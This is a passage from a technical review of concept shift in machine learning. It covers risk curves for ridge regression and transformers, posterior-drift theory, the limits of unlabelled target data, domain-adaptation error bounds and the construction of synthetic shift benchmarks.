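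If the high-variance features stop mattering instead, the risk starts at 0.5 and rises to 1 because the model first learns the half of the rule that no longer applies. The risk then falls back to 0.5 as the model learns the other half. With variances only ten times apart, the stages overlap, so the real curves have shallower dips and lower peaks, but Nguyen and colleagues find the same two shapes.

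These curves resemble double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak where the number of examples is close to the number of parameters, and falls again. Double descent happens even without shift. It comes from variance, because a model with too weak a penalty is very sensitive to noise near that peak. Nguyen and colleagues rule it out as the cause by tuning the penalty for the source, which removes the double descent peak. In their formulas, concept shift affects only the bias, the systematic part of the error, and not the variance.

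The turns depend on the form of the penalty. Ordinary ridge regression penalises all coefficients equally. Weighting each squared coefficient by its feature's variance instead is equivalent to rescaling the features to equal variance, which restores the single threshold. If the high-variance coefficients shrink to a fraction k of their original values and the others stay the same, κ cos θ becomes (1 + k)/2. This is never below ½, so additional data do no harm under the weighted penalty.

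### Experiments with transformers and images

The exact formula holds for infinitely many features, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested it on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. They trained a small eight-layer transformer to do linear regression "in context", which means that it receives a list of input–response pairs and a new input, then predicts the response to the new input without any change to its weights. Inputs had 32 features, and training covered about a million different sets of coefficients.

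The test used 10,000 new sets of coefficients. All the example pairs in a list followed the source coefficients b_S, but the correct answer to the final question followed the target coefficients b_T. The risk closely matched the ridge formula for both shrunken and rotated coefficients. Longer lists of examples lowered the risk when the shift was mild and raised it when the shift was severe.

The match shows that the formula works with only 32 features and with a method learned from data. It is weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because earlier work had argued that transformers trained on this task behave like optimal ridge regression. The paper also gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 128 for the results, but its noise variance of 0.5 implies a ratio of about 64. This discrepancy would change how fast the curves should rise or fall, but not their direction.

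Another test shrank the high-variance coefficients and left the others unchanged. Transformers trained on unequal-variance features followed the curve for the weighted penalty. For those trained on equal-variance features, risk peaked at intermediate list lengths, at a higher level than ordinary ridge regression would produce. The training data therefore affected how much the same shift hurt the transformers' performance.

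To test whether the effect extends to classification, Nguyen and colleagues trained logistic regression on 10,000 to 60,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). They then altered the test images using principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a combination of fixed patterns, called components, ordered by how much their strength varies between images. They kept the high-variance components and shuffled the low-variance ones among the test images, so that the shuffled components carried no information about the label. When they left few components intact, models trained on more images had lower test accuracy.

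Shuffling the components of real images is not a pure concept shift, which requires their joint distribution to stay the same. Shuffling preserves each component's distribution but changes the joint distribution, because the components, though uncorrelated, are not independent. In the ridge model, the joint distribution would stay the same because uncorrelated Gaussian features are independent.

Suppose four equally common classes have their inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, ½) and (0, −½). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so they are the principal components, and the second has lower variance. If we shuffle the second coordinate among the inputs, each coordinate takes the same values as often as before. But a quarter of the inputs now lie at corners such as (1, ½) and another quarter at (0, 0), so half of the target inputs are at points with no source inputs. In MNIST, shuffling can similarly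 combine the outline of one digit with the fine detail of another. Some of the lost accuracy may come from these unfamiliar combinations, which would be covariate shift.

The comparison between training sizes also confounds the amount of data with the length of training. Every model went through its training images 2,000 times in batches of 500, so the smallest training set produced 40,000 updates and the largest 240,000. Low-variance components can take longer to learn, so the extra updates may account for part of the apparent effect of more data.

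### Squared error and classification error

The ridge threshold does not carry over to classification. Under the θ/180° rule for inputs that look the same in every direction, a rotated linear boundary does better than chance until the rotation reaches 90°. At 60°, where source data do not reduce the risk of ridge regression, a classifier that has learned the source boundary still gets two thirds of target cases right. Shrinking the coefficients does not reduce accuracy, because it does not change the sign of any prediction.

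More data can even push the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose someone uses ridge regression as a classifier by looking only at the sign of its output, and the correct label is the sign of b_T·x. With many features of equal variance, the part of the estimate that is perpendicular to b_S is also nearly perpendicular to b_T. The angle φ between the estimate and b_T therefore satisfies

cos φ = r cos θ

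where r is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and b_S. More source data bring r closer to 1, which reduces φ for any rotation below 90° and increases it for any rotation above. For a 75° rotation and the noise level in the table, going from one example per feature to unlimited data raises the squared-error risk from 1.18 to 1.48 but lowers the classification error from 44.9% to 41.7%.

By this argument, if all features have the same variance, removing features should never make more data harmful to a linear classifier, because cos θ = √q is never negative. The difference in variance can instead explain the falling accuracy on images. In the two-stage example where the low-variance features stop mattering, a classifier that has learned only the high-variance coefficients makes no errors. Once it has learned the others too, its boundary is 45° away from the correct one (after rescaling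 the features to equal variance), and its error is 25%. Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the low-variance components, so their image results fit this pattern, subject to the two weaknesses above.

### Adding source data to a target sample

So far the learner has had only source data. If it also has a few labelled target cases, it could train on those alone, but adding source data can make the classifier more stable. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) examines this with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two classes. It keeps the number of target cases fixed and adds more and more cases from a different distribution. If the two distributions differ enough, the target error first falls and then rises, because the added cases reduce variance but also pull the classifier towards the wrong boundary.

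The position of a boundary on a single feature shows the trade-off. Suppose one case of either kind estimates the position with variance 1, and the source boundary lies a distance Δ from the target boundary. Averaging over n_T target cases and n_S source cases gives a mean squared error of

1/(n_T + n_S) + [n_S Δ/(n_T + n_S)]²

With ten target cases and Δ = 0.4, the error is 0.100 without source data, 0.084 with five source cases and 0.128 with fifty. It approaches 0.16 as source cases come to far outnumber target cases. With Δ = 0.2, the error keeps falling as source cases are added, from 0.100 towards 0.04.

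The error rises only if the learner treats source and target cases alike. The rise also depends on how good the target-only estimate was. The error turns upwards only if 2n_TΔ² is greater than 1, so a shift that is harmless with ten target cases can matter with a hundred. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* reports a rise even with 500 target cases when the classes overlap heavily.

### When the best decisions agree

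Source data need not mislead at all if only the noise in the labels has changed. With η_S(x) and η_T(x) again the probabilities of a positive label, the posterior-drift model of Cai and Wei requires

(η_S(x) − ½)(η_T(x) − ½) ≥ 0 for every x

|η_S(x) − ½| ≥ C|η_T(x) − ½|^γ for every x

The upper condition keeps the best decision the same in both domains. The lower condition limits how noisy the source labels can be, given how noisy the target labels are. C is a constant, and Cai and Wei call γ the relative signal exponent. Since the target label probability's distance from ½ is below 1, a larger γ lets the source labels be closer to coin flips.

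To find the majority label at a point where that label has probability ½ + m, a learner needs on the order of 1/m² labels. Suppose C = 1, γ = 2 and the target probability is 0.6. Then m is 0.1 for the target but may be as small as 0.01 for the source, so about 100 target labels could be as useful as 10,000 source labels.

Cai and Wei add three standard assumptions. The inputs in both domains cover the same region, with densities that stay between fixed positive limits. The target probability changes smoothly, so that |η_T(x) − η_T(x′)| is at most a constant times ‖x − x′‖^β, with β between 0 and 1. The margin assumption from the previous section holds with exponent α. With d features, n_S source examples and n_T target examples, the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

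(n_S^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_T)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

This is the minimax rate, the best performance achievable on the worst pair of distributions that the assumptions allow. A nearest-neighbour classifier that weights source and target examples differently achieves it.

The formula also shows how many target examples a source sample can replace. A source sample of size n_S contributes as much as n_S^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) target examples, so on average one source example is equivalent to n_S^(2β(1−γ)/(2γβ+d)) target examples. If γ = 1, the two are equivalent. For two features and β = 1, a source sample of 2,000 is equivalent to about 160 target examples if γ = 2, and about 120,000 if γ = 0.3, the value in Cai and Wei's simulations. These figures ignore constant factors, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful. When γ is below 1, source examples contribute more than target examples because their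 labels are more reliable where target labels are close to coin flips.

If γ is above 1, the average value of a source example falls as the sample grows, but the total value keeps growing, so the excess risk goes to zero even with no target data. In *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, Liu, Li and Shang (2020) show that the excess risk can fall faster if the source probabilities are also smooth, which Cai and Wei do not assume. With two features, α = 1, γ = 0.5 and both smoothness exponents equal to 1, ten times as much source data divides the excess risk by 10 instead of about 4.6. Liu and colleagues still assume that the best decisions agree.

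That condition excludes every shift that moves the boundary. In the clinic, a patient whose readings sum to 1.1 is certainly positive under the old guideline and certainly negative under the new one, so the product in the condition is −¼. Adding more old labels does not reduce the 18% error of a classifier trained on them. With noise-free labels, the condition allows no concept shift, because two probabilities that are each 0 or 1 and lie on the same side of ½ must be equal. Cai and Wei's result therefore applies only to noisier or cleaner versions of one rule, and it does not imply that source data can correct for a displaced box or a rotated boundary.

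### When the boundary moves by a simple adjustment

*A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* allows the boundary to move, but only in a restricted way. With logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], the model is

logit η_T(x) = logit η_S(x) + a·T(x)

where T(x) is a short list of known functions of the input and a is a list of unknown weights. The source rule can be as complicated as it likes, provided that the difference between the rules is simple. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with equal shares, logit η_S(x) = 2x. Adding the constant log 9 gives the target with 90% positives and its shifted boundary. Adding −4x instead turns 2x into −2x, which is an inversion. (The paper treats label shift as the case where T(x) = 1, but its formula for the constant has the wrong sign.)

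Estimation takes two steps. The learner estimates η_S from the source data, then holds that estimate fixed and fits a to the labelled target data by logistic regression. If the source probabilities have smoothness β, the best achievable excess risk is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

(n_S^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(k/n_T))^(1+α)

where k is the number of weights in a. Source data reduce the term on the left and target data the term on the right, and neither can substitute for the other. With a fixed number of target labels, extra source data eventually stop helping, whereas in Cai and Wei's model they help indefinitely.

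In return, the model needs few target labels. With ten features and α = β = 1, a classifier trained on target data alone needs 64 times as many examples to halve its guaranteed excess risk. If source data are plentiful, the linear adjustment needs only twice as many target examples, because the target term in its guarantee does not depend on the number of features. The paper applies the method to ten-year mortality in the UK Biobank, a large health study in which most participants have European ancestry and relatively few are Asian or British Asian. A model adapted from the larger group predicted deaths in the smaller group more accurately than the standard baselines, with both logistic regression and random forests.

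The adjustment still cannot describe the clinic's new threshold. If the source labels are noise-free, logit η_S is plus or minus infinity everywhere, and adding a finite number to it changes nothing. Even with noisy labels, the approach depends on a T(x) that includes the actual change and on target labels to fit it.

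## What unlabelled target data cannot show

The linear adjustment needs labelled target data, which may be slow or expensive to collect. Unlabelled inputs are usually easy to get. For example, a bank sees every card payment immediately but may wait weeks to learn which ones were fraudulent. Many methods therefore learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, a setting called unsupervised domain adaptation. Without further assumptions, these methods cannot detect or correct a pure concept shift, however many target inputs they have, because the shift does not change the input distribution.

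### Two worlds with the same inputs

*Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates the problem with a classifier that separates cats from dogs. In one possible future, nothing changes. In another, the two labels swap, so every picture's correct label is the opposite of what it was, but the pictures are the same. The argument has four steps:

1. The labelled source data follow the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the unlabelled target inputs.
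2. A method turns these data into a classifier h. Because the data look the same in both worlds, the method cannot produce one classifier for the first world and another for the second. (If it uses random numbers, it has the same chance of producing any given classifier in both.)
3. At every input, the correct label in one world is the wrong label in the other, so h makes a mistake in exactly one of them.
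4. The two target errors therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

Keeping the source rule gives 0% error in one world and 100% in the other. Tossing a coin for every picture gives an expected error of 50% in both, and no method has a lower worst-case expected error. More unlabelled target inputs don't help, because this is true even if the method knows P(X) exactly.

A smaller change in the concept guarantees a smaller worst-case error. If the two possible target concepts differ on a region of probability D, a classifier's errors under the two concepts add up to at least D, so one of them is at least D/2. Suppose the clinic's guideline may have moved from 1 to 1.2. A threshold of about 1.095 has an error of 9% whether or not it moved, and no other threshold has a lower worst-case error. Someone who thinks the change unlikely would do better to keep the old threshold,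 but nobody can tell from the readings how likely it is.

Unlabelled inputs become useful once an assumption ties them to the labels. Under label shift, for example, a new mix of classes usually produces a new mix of inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains how to recover the new class shares from a classifier's predictions. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, the classifier labels 84.1% of positive cases and 15.9% of negative cases as positive. If it labels 77.3% of target cases as positive, the share π of positive cases must satisfy

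0.841π + 0.159(1 − π) = 0.773

which gives π = 90%. If we apply the same method to the clinic after its threshold rises to 1.2, it gives the wrong answer. The old classifier makes no mistakes on the source and still labels half of all patients positive, so the method reports a positive share of 50%. The true share has fallen to 32%.

### Shift detectors and importance weights

Many organisations monitor incoming data for signs of shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways to do this on image data. All of them test the hypothesis that P(X) is the same in both domains. They include:

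- testing each feature separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions;
- testing all features together with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of the two samples after a nonlinear transformation;
- training a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then checking on new cases whether it beats chance;
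- comparing the outputs of the original classifier on source and target inputs.

Under pure concept shift, the source and target inputs have the same distribution. A test of that hypothesis at the 5% significance level therefore raises an alarm about 5% of the time, however many inputs have changed labels. Collecting 10,000 target inputs instead of 10 doesn't raise that rate. The classifier's outputs add no information. They are functions of the inputs, so their distribution also stays the same, and neither the average confidence nor the share of positive predictions changes.

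Rabanser and colleagues simulated changes to the inputs and to the class frequencies, so their results are not evidence about pure concept shift. They note that nobody can compute the target error directly without labels. To judge whether a shift is harmful, they suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target domain and testing the original classifier on them. If P(X) has not changed, that confidence is meaningless and the selected inputs amount to a random sample. Labelling them could still reveal the shift, but the domain classifier would not have helped to find it.

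Importance weighting has the same limitation. Under pure concept shift, the source and target input densities are equal, so their ratio, the weight, is 1 everywhere and the weighted fit is identical to the source-only fit. In practice the ratio is unknown, and *Environment and Distribution Shift* estimates it by training a logistic regression to separate equal numbers of source and target inputs, then setting the weight to e^(g(x)), where g(x) is the log-odds that x came from the target. When the input distributions are identical, the best g is zero everywhere. An estimate from a finite sample varies around zero, so the weights add noise to the fit without correcting for the shift.

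When both kinds of shift occur, weighting corrects only the covariate shift. Suppose the clinic's branch for patients with x₁ above 0.5 also adopts the threshold of 1.2. Giving source patients above 0.5 a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0 reproduces the branch's mix of readings. But the source labels still follow the old guideline, so a classifier that learns them perfectly has an error of 20% at the branch.

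### Bounds on the target error

A bound on target error can show which quantities matter and which of them unlabelled data can measure. The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier h in the class H from which the learner chooses,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_H(P_S, P_T) + λ*

- ε_S(h) is the source error, which labelled source data can estimate.
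- d_H compares the two input distributions. For any two classifiers in H, take the region where they disagree and find the difference between its source and target probabilities. The largest such difference is d_H, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it if H is not too flexible.
- λ* is the lowest combined error, ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′), that any single classifier h′ in H can achieve. Estimating it requires target labels.

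The version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow. (Some papers define the distance with a factor of 2 and write ½ in front of it. Zhao and colleagues drop the 2 from the definition but keep the ½, which makes the middle term too small.)

The bound of Zhao and colleagues replaces λ* with a direct comparison of the two concepts:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d̃_H(P_S, P_T) + min{E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|}

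Here d̃_H is a similar distance that also covers classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1. It compares the probabilities of regions where two classifiers' outputs differ by more than some threshold. E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. Unlike λ*, the last term doesn't depend on H.

Under pure concept shift, this bound reduces to ε_S(h) + D, the upper limit of the disagreement-mass rule. The Ben-David bound also reduces to this if H contains the source concept. Its distance d_H is zero, and λ* equals D because the source concept has source error 0 and target error D, and no hypothesis can have a combined error below D.

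If H contains neither concept, λ* can be larger than D. For example, if the source and target domains are identical and the best classifier in H has an error of 10%, D is zero but λ* is 20%.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a related bound that uses the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any region. The bound limits the gap in target error between the classifier trained on source data and the best target classifier in H. When the input distributions are identical, this gap is at most 2D plus a term for the finite source sample.

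Full inversion is the extreme case. D is 1, so both bounds allow any target error from 0 to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect on the source has a target error of 100%. Its source error and the distance between the input distributions are both zero, as they were before the inversion. A practitioner can estimate these two terms without target labels, but they do not reveal the inversion, because all of the target error comes from the third term.

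*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions a learner needs when it has only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) summarises such results as showing that a small distance between source and target inputs and a small λ* are both necessary, and that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either.

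Even under covariate shift, a small distance between the source and target input distributions does not guarantee that a classifier trained on the source will work on the target. Suppose source inputs are the even thousandths between 0 and 1, all positive, and target inputs are the odd thousandths, all negative. A single rule labels both sets correctly, so this is covariate shift. If H contains only classifiers with a single threshold, the distance between the two input distributions is 0.002. Yet a classifier that learns "always positive" from the source is wrong on every target input, and λ* is about 1.

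### Aligning the two domains

Many neural networks for domain adaptation are trained to reduce the first two terms of the Ben-David bound. They convert each input into a list of features, called a representation, and a label classifier learns from the representations of the labelled source data. In a domain-adversarial neural network, a second classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell source representations from target ones. Training adjusts the representation so that the label classifier does well on the source and the discriminator does badly.

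Adversarial alignment does not reduce target error under pure concept shift. The source and target inputs already have the same distribution, so any representation of them does too. The discriminator therefore cannot tell the domains apart better than chance, even at the start of training, and provides no useful signal. A network that learns the source concept perfectly still has a target error of D, the fraction of inputs on which the two concepts disagree.

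Alignment can also create errors. The clinic's referral branch, where 90% of patients are positive instead of 50%, uses the same guideline, so a classifier that has learned the guideline makes no mistakes at either site. But if a network produces representations with identical distributions at the two sites, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of patients positive at both. If it makes no mistakes on the source, that share is 50%, so it wrongly labels at least 40% of the referral branch's patients negative.

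Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If Z is the representation and the class frequencies differ by at least as much as the distributions of Z do,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½[d_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − d_JS(P_S(Z), P_T(Z))]²

where d_JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Reducing the distance between the representations raises the minimum combined error. Using separate transformations for source and target inputs does not avoid the problem.

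*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) derives the special case of perfect alignment and no source error, and calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ. The formula gives a rather weak lower bound, though. For the referral branch, it gives a combined error of at least 7.3%, while counting positive predictions gives at least 40%.

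The formula also cannot detect an inversion of two equally common classes, because swapping them leaves their frequencies unchanged. In Zhao and colleagues' example in which preprocessing causes an inversion, both domains have equal class shares, so the guaranteed minimum is zero even though λ* rises from 0 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a domain-adversarial network on digit images from MNIST and USPS (both handwritten) and SVHN (house numbers). In four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then declined gradually, while training accuracy on the source kept rising. They attribute the decline to the different digit frequencies in the datasets. The results fit that explanation, but none of the four pairs had equal frequencies, so they don't rule out other causes, such as overfitting to the source.

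### Comparing concepts where the inputs do not overlap

The concept term in Zhao and colleagues' bound has another problem when some target inputs lie outside the support of the source. Chen and Xia point out that P(Y|X) has no definite value at inputs that never occur. Averaging the source concept over the target inputs can therefore give an arbitrary result.

The concept term can be arbitrary, as the same example shows before preprocessing, when source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. If we apply both rules as written (positive above −0.5 for the source, positive below 1.5 for the target) to the inputs of both domains, the term is ½. If we instead extend the source rule so that it agrees with the target rule between 1 and 2, the term is 0. If we extend each rule into the other domain so that it always disagrees with the rule there, the term is 1. All three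 versions describe the same two domains, so no amount of data would let us choose between them.

(Zhao and colleagues use the value ½ to argue that their bound is tighter than the Ben-David bound here. They give λ* as 1 for classifiers that label a single interval negative. But the classifier that labels only the inputs from −1 to −0.5 negative has errors of 0% and 50%, so λ* is also ½.)

The pairing measure of Chen and Xia avoids the problem. Its definition has three steps:

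1. Pair the source inputs with the target inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This is an optimal-transport problem, like moving a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort. A penalty of size β discourages pairings that are far from random, which smooths the pairing and makes it unique.
2. For each pair, measure how much the label distributions differ. With two classes this is |η_S(x_S) − η_T(x_T)|, which is 0 or 1 for noise-free labels.
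3. Average this difference over all pairs. The result, S_Cpt, measures concept shift, and the minimum from the pairing step, S_Cov, measures covariate shift.

With very little smoothing, the pairing matches each source input in the even and odd thousandths example with a neighbour 0.001 away. Every pair has opposite labels, so S_Cpt is 1. Under the usual definition, this case is harmless covariate shift, but the S_Cpt value correctly indicates that the source labels are useless for the target.

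The measure is less informative when the two sets of inputs are far apart. In the example with inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, every pairing has an average distance of 2, so the penalty selects a random pairing and S_Cpt is ½. The penalty makes this value definite, but the value isn't evidence that the rule changed, since one classifier is perfect in both domains. The measure relies on the assumption that nearby inputs should have similar labels, and in this example no source input is near a target input.

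### The bound and its estimator

The bound of Chen and Xia is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h L′ S_Cov + L S_Cpt

L_h is the most the classifier's output can change when the input moves by one unit. L and L′ are the most the loss can change when the label or the output changes by one unit. For absolute loss, |y − h(x)|, both are 1. Unlike the bound of Zhao and colleagues, this one also covers noisy labels, several classes and regression.

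A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 jumps at its boundary, so its L_h is infinite and the bound is useless unless the inputs stay the same. The bound is better suited to classifiers that output probabilities, but it is still loose for steep ones. The confidence formula used earlier, 1/(1 + e^(−10d)), has a maximum slope of 2.5. If the inputs move by an average of 0.4, the covariate term is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, the largest possible absolute loss, even if no labels change.

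To estimate S_Cpt, Chen and Xia compute the pairing from the inputs alone, then average the differences between the observed source and target labels in each pair. The averaging requires labels from both domains, so the two-worlds argument still applies. The method breaks the shift into a covariate part and a concept part. It isn't needed to estimate the target error, because anyone with labelled target cases can run the classifier on them and count the mistakes.

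S_Cov is hard to estimate in high dimensions, where two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. With many features, the resulting bias shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d is the number of features. In ten dimensions, halving the bias takes about 1,000 times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between the halves, and subtracting its square from the squared distance between the domains.

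Label noise causes a different bias, because two noisy labels can disagree even if the underlying probabilities are the same. Suppose both domains have the same concept and noise flips each label independently with probability 25%. Two paired labels then differ with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, so the estimated concept shift is about 37.5% even though there is none.

Chen and Xia proved an upper limit on the bias and tested it on simulated data with numerical labels and a true concept shift of 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in both domains, the estimated shift was 0.14 too high. With a standard deviation of 2, it was 1.45 too high, an error larger than the shift itself.

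A very large β makes the pairing random. With two equally common classes, S_Cpt is then ½ whether no labels change or all of them do. Chen and Xia recommend a small β. On representations from one of their image experiments, raising β from 0.001 to 0.2 changed the estimate of S_Cpt by only about 3% and cut the computing time from 15 seconds to 7.

### Experiments with the Chen–Xia bound

Chen and Xia compared their bound with that of Zhao and colleagues on synthetic data with ten features. The source inputs follow a standard Gaussian. Each input x has a soft label, 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), rather than a random draw of 0 or 1, and w has length 1. To create the target domains, they moved the inputs, rotated w by an angle θ, and added an offset to w·x. They trained a logistic regression on the source.

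The covariate shift had little effect on the test error because the learner could represent the source concept almost exactly. As the covariate shift, the rotation or the offset grew, the newer bound became tighter than the older one. Calculating the older bound required knowing both true concepts, which is possible only in simulations.

The experiment shows that the newer bound can be tighter, but it does not isolate the problem of mismatched supports. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, even after it is moved, so the two supports are identical and both concepts are defined for every input. Chen and Xia nevertheless take the result as confirmation that undefined concepts make the older bound loose.

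The soft labels also limit how severe the concept shift can be. If the inputs stay the same, even fully reversing w changes the average label by only about 0.35, whereas inverting noise-free labels changes it by 1.

The other three experiments use existing datasets. One dataset, from a Kaggle competition to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, contains 9,000 mutations across 180 enzyme families. Chen and Xia trained a small neural network on the 60 families with the lowest pretraining error and treated each of the other 120 as a separate target. Errors and bounds varied widely between families, but the bound was generally slightly above the error. Most of the bound came from the concept term, which Chen and Xia identify as the reason competitors found this temperature hard to predict for new families.

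That conclusion depends on the 20 input features. If an unrecorded property affects an enzyme's stability and differs between families, P(Y|X) will also differ between them, even if the same chemistry applies to all of them. Label noise would also inflate the concept term. Using the easiest families as the source may have made the others look more different than a random split would have.

For images, Chen and Xia used ColoredMNIST, 70,000 digits whose colour relates to the label differently in each domain, and PACS, 9,991 pictures of objects in different artistic styles. They applied their measures to the networks' representations, which had 128 features for ColoredMNIST and 2,048 for PACS, and treated the final layer as the classifier. They compared ordinary training with CORAL and MMD, two methods that align representations across domains, and calculated the bound at regular intervals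 during training.

On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the test error closely, and the two alignment methods tended to give lower bounds and lower errors than ordinary training. So alignment can help when P(Y|X) differs between domains, perhaps by removing a misleading feature. On PACS, the bound was much looser. It still rose and fell with the test error within each training run, so it is more useful for comparing stages of training than for predicting the size of the error.

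### The price of finding out

Target labels can reveal a concept shift, and it may not take many. If we label n random target cases, the chance that none of them falls in the disagreement region is (1 − D)^n. For at least a 95% chance of finding one, n must satisfy (1 − D)^n ≤ 0.05, or

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − D) ≈ 3/D

The approximation holds for small D because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − D) is about −D. A disagreement mass of 1% requires 299 labels, 8% requires 36, and the clinic's 18% requires 16. Under a full inversion, as in the two worlds of cats and dogs, one reliable label is enough to tell them apart.

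The cases must be a random sample, because the inputs don't show where the labels have changed. The count also assumes noise-free labels and a classifier that has learned the source concept perfectly, so that a single mistake proves a change. If the classifier has a 3% error rate on the source domain, one mistake is only weak evidence of a change. Detecting a rise to 11% takes roughly 100 labels, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the change.

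Finding one changed label doesn't show where the new boundary lies. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled target sample to look for the regions where an old classifier fails. They mark each of the classifier's predictions as right or wrong, then train a second model, the audit model, on part of the sample to predict whether the classifier will be right.

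With two classes, this is enough to correct the old classifier, because if the audit model estimates a 20% chance that an answer is correct, the other answer has an 80% chance. The audit model needs more labels after a rotation, where it has to learn the shape of two wedges, than after a full inversion, where it only has to learn that the old classifier is always wrong. Zhou and colleagues use the rest of the sample to build prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. That guarantee holds on average over target cases for any shift, even if the audit model is poor.

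## Building a synthetic shift by moving labels or moving inputs

A benchmark for concept shift needs source and target domains that differ in a way the designer knows exactly. Designers usually start with labelled source data and build the target either by relabelling, which keeps every input but changes the rule that labels it, or by transforming, which applies a function T, such as a rotation, to every input and keeps its original label.

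Moving labels and moving inputs can shift a boundary to the same place. When the clinic raises its threshold for x₁ + x₂ from 1 to 1.2, it relabels patients whose readings haven't changed. If it had instead kept its threshold and bought a machine that reads 0.1 too high on each marker, the diagnoses would stay the same, but the correct boundary on the new readings would again be x₁ + x₂ = 1.2. In either case, a classifier trained before the change has an error of 18%, and every error is a false positive.

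The new threshold lowers the share of positive patients from 50% to 32% without changing P(X). The new machine leaves that share at 50% but changes the readings, and 19% of patients now have at least one reading above 1, which never happened in the source. Unlabelled readings would be enough to detect the machine's fault, which subtracting 0.1 from each reading would correct, but not to detect the new threshold. In general, relabelling preserves P(X) but can change the class frequencies, while transforming the inputs preserves the class frequencies but can change P(X).

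### Relabelling

*Effect of Synthetic Corruptions on Toy Dataset*, a code example for the Python library biquality-learn, shows relabelling alongside three other synthetic shifts. It starts with 500 points from the two-moons dataset, which has two interlocking crescents, one per class. To produce concept drift, the code leaves the inputs unchanged and flips labels with a probability that depends on the input. It produces the other three shifts by resampling, which changes how often certain inputs, classes or clusters within a class appear. The code then fits the same type of classifier to the original and the drifted labels and plots both decision boundaries.

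Relabelling guarantees that a shift is pure, but it moves the boundary only if it reverses the more probable label somewhere.

### Transforming

If T is invertible, the target rule follows from the source rule:

P_T(y|x) = P_S(y|T⁻¹x)

The label probabilities at a target input x are those of the source input that T maps to x. The shift is a pure concept shift only if T leaves P(X) unchanged. When inputs are uniform on the unit square, swapping the two coordinates leaves P(X) unchanged, and so does replacing each coordinate with 1 minus itself. In the clinic example, the swap doesn't change the rule, because x₁ + x₂ is the same in either order. Replacing each reading with 1 minus itself turns x₁ + x₂ > 1 into x₁ + x₂ < 1, which is a full inversion.

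With noise-free labels, a classifier that has learned f_S perfectly has a target error of

P_S[f_S(T(x)) ≠ f_S(x)]

This is the share of source inputs that T moves across the old boundary. It equals D when T preserves P(X). When T moves inputs outside the source support, the source data no longer determine f_S(T(x)), and the error depends on how the classifier extrapolates.

If T destroys information or varies at random, several source inputs can end up at the same x, and the formula for P_T(y|x) must average over them. For example, Sahoo, Shanmugam and Guttag (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data*, change the brightness, contrast or rotation of each image by a random amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They call μ the severity of the shift and σ its range.

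The method uses only unlabelled target images and the source classifier to search for a transformation that undoes the change, favouring transformations that make the classifier more confident. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it roughly matched a classifier trained on target images for every contrast shift and for darkened images. It did worse on brightened images, because overexposure removes colour that no transformation can restore. The method also requires the shift to change the inputs, so it cannot correct a pure concept shift.

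### Three worked examples

Rotating a standard two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, with positive cases at x₁ > 0, by 30° about its centre turns the class boundary by 30° but leaves the input distribution unchanged. This is a pure concept shift, and the θ/180° rule gives a source-only error of 16.7%. Relabelling the original points with the rotated rule would produce the same target domain.

Doubling the cloud's standard deviation along x₁ makes the same rotation tilt the cloud, so P(X) changes too. The source-only error falls to 8.9%, because fewer inputs lie close enough to the boundary to cross it. If the positive cases are instead those with x₂ > 0, the error rises to 27.3%. The error from a given rotation therefore depends on the shape of the cloud and the direction of the boundary through it.

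In the translated Gaussian pair, the source has two equally common classes with means −1 and +1 and variance 1, and the target moves both classes to the right by 1. The rule moves by the same distance, from η_S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) to η_T(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x−1))). As calculated earlier, the source-only error rises from 15.9% to 26.1%. If the inputs had moved but kept the old rule, the error would have fallen to 14.1%, because more inputs would lie far from the boundary. The changed rule adds 12.0 points to that figure.

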